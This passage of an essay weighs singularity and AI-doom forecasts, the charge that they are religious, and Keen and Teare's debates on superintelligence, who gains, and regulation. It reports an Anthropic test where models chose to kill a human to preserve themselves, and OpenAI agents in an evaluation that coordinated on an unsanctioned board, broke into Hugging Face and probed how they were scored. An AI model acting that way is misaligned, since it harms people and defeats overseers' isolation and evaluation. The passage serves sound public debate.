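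Wishful belief therefore makes an enthusiast's testimony worthless as evidence without making the claim false. Even a thousand wishful enthusiasts would leave the listener's estimate at 20 percent. Their testimony would lower it only if they were more likely to predict the Singularity when it isn't coming than when it is, and wanting it doesn't have that effect. So a critic who exposes the wish can cancel the rise from 20 to 43 percent but can't lower the estimate below 20. The same reasoning applies to financial incentives, such as the one Geraci thinks Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, now has to say AGI is near.

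Discounting a believer's claims also makes sense only when they rest on his testimony. Kurzweil's figures on how much computing a dollar buys are public, so readers can check them without relying on his state of mind.

Fear of death is also a suspect explanation because it can account for opposite beliefs. In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, Watkins (2025) applies it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who argues that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. Watkins thinks Yudkowsky has confused "a very human obsession with death" with fear of a machine god. Watkins may be right, but if the same anxiety makes one man expect eternal life from AI and another expect extinction, it explains little about why either reached his conclusion and doesn't show which is right.

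### Whether anything could refute it

Only the charge that no event could refute the belief bears directly on the claim, since the other two concern the people who hold it. If every possible event is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, no event can raise or lower its probability, and the listener's estimate stays at 20 percent. The claim might still be true, but nobody would have grounds for confidence in it.

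Kurzweil's defenders can fairly reply that his forecasts carry dates and can fail, as his prediction about life expectancy already has once. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, told AP that the scientific case for ideas like Kurzweil's is "in no way stronger than the case for a religious afterlife". That may be a fair view of the evidence so far, but it overlooks that Kurzweil's forecast, unlike a claim about an afterlife, can be tested, because anyone alive in 2046 can see whether people have merged with machines.

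Kevin Kelly, whom Keen had answered on the duty to develop technology, objects that people can recognise a singularity only in retrospect, as Gilman (2026) reports in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*. Kelly's example is language, a singularity that early humans did not recognise as it happened. He adds that every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment before liftoff, so the AI singularity is always "about to happen".

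He is right about the mathematics. If computing power doubles every year, a graph that starts in 2026 has the same shape as one that starts in 2016, with the numbers on the vertical axis multiplied by 1,024. No point on the curve marks a takeoff. A forecaster can answer this objection only by naming an event outside the curve, and Kurzweil does this for 2029, when he says a machine will pass the Turing test. His prediction for 2045 is much vaguer. He told AP that people will have multiplied their intelligence "a millionfold" by then, but without a unit of measurement, a determined believer could claim that this had happened.

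### The same label for people who fear AI

Critics also apply the religious label to people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, define it carefully. They call the case made by Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares theological because, they say, it consists of untestable theories about ultrapowerful beings that don't exist, supported by parables and long chains of reasoning. Belief in a flat Earth is false but not theological in this sense, because it starts from observations, however badly interpreted.

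Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of its motives, because its makers trained it to seem friendly. In their best example, Barnett and two colleagues reply that a coworker who brings cookies to the office could also be planning to poison everyone, but that nobody should believe this without specific evidence. The three founded an AI company and complain that critics accuse them of destroying the world, so they have a stake in the answer, but readers can check their argument without trusting them.

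It goes too far in one respect, because Yudkowsky and Soares do cite experiments, including one in which several models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves, in a scenario Anthropic had constructed. Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour is human rather than alien. The two sides are now arguing over what an experiment means, so experiments can address a subject that Cegłowski said in 2016 was out of their reach "given our current technology". It is still hard to test what a far more capable system would do. One reader of the essay replied that the dangerous behaviour may not appear until such systems exist. If so, that is a reason both to be cautious and to distrust anyone who is certain.

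Yudkowsky's forecast is harder to refute than Kurzweil's. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* calls Yudkowsky a "doomsday cultist" and asks by what date he would admit that he was wrong. He predicts that everyone will die if somebody builds superintelligence, so no calendar date can refute him. Nobody would be left to confirm the prediction if it came true, but it would be refuted if somebody built superintelligence and people survived.

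Both camps now also use the label as an insult. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in April 2026, the investor Marc Andreessen blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult". In June 2026, Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* was still recommending Cegłowski's talk as an argument against the doomers. Torres places people who want to speed AI up and people who want to stop it in one "secular religion". Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* responds to the label by saying that if working together for a better world makes a religion, "I'm all for religion." Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community that Yudkowsky helped to found, told Religion News Service that grouping the two sides together hides an important disagreement. Brennan said Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety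 advocates think it could kill everyone or make them immortal. Because critics apply the label to such different predictions, it can't help anyone choose between them.

Keen doesn't apply the comparison with religion evenly. He called Kurzweil a prophet, but he uses the term "moral panic" when writing about people who fear AI. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt had accused them of running a "Panic Campaign". In the *Keen On America* notes, Keen says he is "not so sure", then concedes that her analysis of "this moral panic" is not "entirely absurd". A moral panic is an exaggerated alarm, and people can join one without any faith. (The notes to another episode describe such fears as science fiction, but attribute that view to the guest, Adam Becker.) Keen gives no reason for the difference, and the resemblance to religion he relies on is at least as close in Yudkowsky's case, since the Book of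 Revelation has a last judgment as well as a new Jerusalem.

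## Whether superintelligence is coming, and who would gain from it

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay forecasting the next decade of AI, and Keen discussed it on his show. Keen writes in his episode notes that Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence will "inevitably arrive by 2027". Aschenbrenner also wrote that "You can see the future first in San Francisco". Keen answers that he lives in San Francisco and sees "excessive wealth, massive homelessness and the super stupidity of a liberal ruling class".

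This is a fair comment on who has gained from the technology industry so far, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. A laboratory could build superintelligence in a city where people sleep on the street. Aschenbrenner had extrapolated trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. To answer him, Keen needed a reason to think that these trends would stop or that they don't lead to superintelligence.

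Keen also gets Aschenbrenner's forecast wrong, as he did with Kurzweil's 2029 date. Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected superintelligence by the end of the decade, so neither date has passed.

### Keith Teare's case

Keen's partner in that episode was Keith Teare, who expects much the same future as Aschenbrenner. Teare is a British-American investor with money in the industry he defends. He co-founded TechCrunch and publishes the newsletter *That Was the Week*, which he and Keen regularly argue about on the show.

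Teare thinks that people make technology and are responsible for what comes of it. In an episode on human agency, Keen reports that Teare called optimism a "false God" because hoping for a better future doesn't build one. Keen replied that this future is vulnerable to the whims of "imminent trillionaires like Elon Musk". In *That Sounds Incredibly Boring*, Keen (2026) quotes Teare as saying that nobody can be confident about human decisions, but "You can be confident on the potential of technology."

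Teare is just as confident that the technology is safe. "AI is not dangerous," he says in the episode that Keen introduces in *Just Say It Out Loud*, where Keen compares him to a Methodist choir. Teare sees AI as the Enlightenment and the industrial revolution combined, and thinks the only danger is believing that it is dangerous. He suspects Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of warning of doom to win the government's backing without its control. Keen is "certainly not so sure" that AI is safe, but in the notes to another Keen On America episode he agrees with Teare that Amodei wants to have his cake and eat it.

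In May 2026 Teare defended his view against Jonathan Rauch of the Brookings Institution, who raised five worries: lost jobs, political upheaval, damage to mental health and thinking, malicious users, and an AI that sets its own agenda and kills everyone. Keen's *Can Keith Teare Convince Jonathan Rauch That AI Is Benign?* summarises Teare's answer that a language model learns correlations between words and uses them to produce a reply one word at a time. Teare considers it no cleverer than a calculator because it has no awareness and no plan, and he attributes any harm to what people do with it. He conceded that legal, accounting and junior consulting jobs are already disappearing, and his argument did not entirely reassure Rauch.

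Teare's description of the mechanism is roughly right, but it doesn't show that the machine is harmless. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. Teare can blame the people who failed to isolate the agents, but an agent, unlike a calculator, can cause harm its makers didn't intend, even if it isn't conscious.

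Teare's comparison also fits badly with his hopes for AI. He expects it to make paid work optional, with everyone fed and warm and the government fading from view. A machine that can do that can also do a good deal of damage, even if people don't consider it intelligent.

Keen called that future "incredibly boring" and said, "I don't want to live in that kind of society." This objection is different from his one about San Francisco and in some tension with it, since the homeless people he sees there might accept some boredom if they also got a home. Under Teare's plan, anyone who wanted to work still could.

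### "Keith says everything, I say nothing"

In August 2025 the two men discussed the week's AI news. OpenAI had upset users by changing ChatGPT's personality, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 15 to 20 percent. In the notes, Keen asks whether everything or nothing is changing and answers, "Keith says everything, I say nothing."

Keen and Teare are talking about different things. Keen's notes support "nothing" with evidence about money and privilege: ten deals took 40 percent of venture capital, Stanford still favoured the children of its graduates, and winner-take-all markets persisted. He also grants that "the technology races forward", so he could accept everything Teare believes about the machines and still maintain that the same people will own them.

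History gives some support to "nothing" as a prediction about power. According to the notes to an earlier Keen On America episode, each digital revolution of the past forty years was supposed to spread power but seems to have concentrated it again. But "nothing" may understate Keen's own worry. The owners of railways and websites needed workers, who could strike, and customers with wages to spend. Owners of machines that can do every job would need workers much less, so power could become far more concentrated than it has ever been.

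### Becker and DiCarlo

Keen has also interviewed guests who disagree about whether superintelligence is a real danger. In 2025 he interviewed Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, about his book *More Everything Forever*. According to Keen's summary, Becker thinks fears of superintelligence are unfounded, partly because they are based on the idea that intelligence is a single measurable trait. He would rather people focused on how companies use existing AI and the resources it consumes. He called current systems "solutions in search of a problem".

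His point about intelligence is a weaker objection to superintelligence than to Kurzweil's "millionfold" increase, because a machine could surpass the best experts in each field without anyone combining the results into a single score.

Christopher DiCarlo, an ethicist who teaches at the University of Toronto, argues in his book *Building a God* that AI will exceed all human intelligence by drawing inferences that people can't, and that people could lose control of it. According to Keen's notes, DiCarlo thinks AI may be more dangerous than nuclear weapons because it could destroy humanity without human intervention. He wants an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to oversee AI.

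Keen jokes that Becker's book should be called *Less Nothing Never*, and he groups DiCarlo with "so many other self-styled ethicists". Neither remark is an argument, and he doesn't take a position in either set of notes on whether superintelligence is possible. He came closer at the end of 2025, when the notes to a Keen On America episode described the AI sceptic Gary Marcus's warnings, including those about the limits of language models and "AGI hype", as "eerily accurate".

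By May 2026, Keen doubted both the utopian and the apocalyptic predictions about AI. In the notes to *That Sounds Incredibly Boring*, he calls the promise of mass abundance "as somnolent as the fear it will wipe out our civilization" and describes AI as "just one chapter in our history". According to the summary, he thinks most people, doomers and optimists alike, are probably wrong about AI, as the biologist Paul Ehrlich was wrong about overpopulation.

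Keen treats novelty the same way in his November 2026 post on ChatGPT's spiritualists. When Kestenbaum says the chatbot's speed is new, Keen answers that Alvin Toffler wrote *Future Shock* in 1970. But Toffler's warning about speed doesn't mean that nothing has sped up since.

### Whether it is coming

Keen is right that most forecasters have been wrong about AI, but recently most of them have underestimated it. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and the superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, so Keen's suspicion of salesmen would have justified discounting their forecasts only a little. Todd, who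 was more bullish than most, had expected models to reach 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September.

Mathematics has changed most visibly. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

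Some sceptics remain unconvinced. In September, Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI "are not able to create superintelligent AI". The mathematical proofs that followed don't refute this, since superintelligence covers every field, not just mathematics.

Mathematics may also be unusually easy to automate, because a computer can check a proof, so a model can attempt a problem many times and learn from each result. Nobody can check a business strategy or a peace treaty that way. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. This gap is the best current reason to expect a delay in reaching superintelligence.

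But the delay may not be long. The researcher Ege Erdil expects slower progress than many others do, yet in a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in late November, he gave even odds of full automation by 2040, five years before Kurzweil's date for the Singularity. He also gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would improve itself past every human expert before 2029.

Rapid progress therefore makes it harder to dismiss superintelligence as fantasy, as Becker does. A sceptic now has to say which abilities machines will not acquire, and why.

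Showing that superintelligence is coming does not confirm the rest of Kurzweil's programme. A superintelligent machine might quickly design a drug against ageing, but doctors would still have to give it to people and wait to see how long they lived. Merging with machines requires brain implants that work and that people want. Shared abundance depends on who owns the machines, which mathematics cannot determine.

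### Who gains

Keen's argument is strongest on ownership. In *Everything Is Possible, Nothing Is Inevitable*, from mid-2025, he called Silicon Valley's promises of abundance "largely self-serving fantasy" and said that, without concrete ways of redistributing the wealth, it would probably go to the few who own the technology. Teare agrees that the market doesn't guarantee a fair share. He sees two possible outcomes, a feudal society or prosperity for everyone.

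Teare defends $3 trillion of investment in AI by predicting that it will add $20 trillion to world GDP by 2035, which at a multiple of 20 would create $400 trillion in company value. Keen calls the reasoning "about $3 trillion worth of madness" but doesn't say where it fails. One fault is that investors normally apply such a multiple to annual profits, and GDP also includes wages, so Teare's calculation works only if the whole $20 trillion becomes profit. If half went to wages, the increase in company value would be $200 trillion. The more widely people share the gains, the weaker his case for the investment becomes, though $200 trillion would still be a large return on $3 trillion.

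Sam Altman apparently expects the gains to be unequal. In April 2026 Keen and Teare discussed a podcast on which Altman had described three possible futures. By Teare's account, Altman favoured the one where abundance gives everyone a much higher standard of living but "also exacerbates inequality". The remark that "even optimism, in Silicon Valley, ends in more inequality" appears in the notes, attributed to neither man.

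A small example shows how both halves of Altman's best case could come true. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, split equally between workers and owners. AI doubles production to 200, but the workers' share falls from 50 percent to 30. Workers now get 60 and owners 140, so everyone is richer but the gap is much wider. If the workers' share fell below 25 percent, they would be poorer than before; at 20 percent, for example, they would get only 40. Keen's complaint covers both outcomes, but they call for different responses. In the first, people might reasonably accept a wider gap in exchange for higher incomes.

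It is too early to tell which outcome is more likely. Keen says that teachers, journalists and lawyers are already being forced into retirement, but gives no figures. AI companies' revenue is growing. Fortune, citing Anthropic's securities filings, reported that the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, although it still made an operating loss.

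The same company's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. But Fortune also reported that a single share, held through the founders' company, carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything except the election of the board. A trust chooses most of the board. The founders can give the money away and keep that vote, so Keen's claim that the internet left power where it was could hold for AI even if the wealth spread.

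Teare proposes a "human wealth fund", modelled on Norway's, that would give people a share of AI companies. In *Kill Bill or Kill Keith?*, Keen says Teare prefers this to nationalisation. Norway's fund was easier to set up because the state owned the oil. Private companies own the leading AI models, so somebody would have to hand over shares or a government would have to take or buy them.

That may be less far-fetched than it was. In *Payback’s a Bitch, Baby!* (June 2026), Keen repeated a rumour that OpenAI had offered the American government a 50 percent stake in a sovereign wealth fund. He thought the deal, if real, would "change everything", and he sounded open to public investment in AI. A year earlier, he had called Altman's Worldcoin, which pays people in cryptocurrency to scan their irises, "chilling". A public fund is much closer to the kind of mechanism he had asked for.

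### Whether people can still choose

Keen and Teare each take the position on human agency that one would expect from the other. The remedies in Keen's 2018 book depend on people's power to shape technology, yet in 2025 he told Teare that "There is no fork in the road". Teare, whom Keen calls a techno-determinist, thinks people choose how to share the gains. If Keen is right that inequality will grow with or without human agency, there is little point in regulating or organising. Elsewhere he agrees with Teare that history need not repeat itself, which is more consistent with his book.

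Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan offer a better argument for agency than Keen's own. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. A hospital has to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and decide who is liable for mistakes before a better model changes much for its patients. Each of these steps gives people a chance to bargain or refuse. The three authors want to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

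Their argument is strongest where AI needs an organisation's cooperation. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need anyone to adopt them. AI research is also a partial exception, because a laboratory can automate its own work without persuading anyone else. Kapoor and his co-authors take that possibility seriously but don't assume it would lead to superintelligence.

Teare thinks government is too slow to help. He says OpenAI caught, stopped and reported the Hugging Face attack faster than any regulator could have. That may be true, but a regulator could have required better isolation before the test began. Officials have also acted. Keen says that by June 2026 the US Commerce Department was telling OpenAI and Anthropic that they needed approval for who could buy their most advanced models, under a supposedly voluntary arrangement. *AI 185 Preference Cascade* records that Senator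 Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced an outright ban on superintelligence in September.

Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group thinks people can't prevent it but can slow it down enough to prepare. That would allow fourteen years, less than the "generation or two" that Keen estimates it takes to repair the damage from a new technology.

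At the end of November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported that a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They would have no reason to propose this if they thought superintelligence was inevitable.

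Such an agreement needs something to measure, as would DiCarlo's international agency. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium. For AI, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied within days that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Even with a better measure, a private agreement would leave the decision with the few executives whose power worries Keen, and they could abandon the agreement whenever a competitor pulled ahead. A law would be harder to abandon, and voters would have some say in it.
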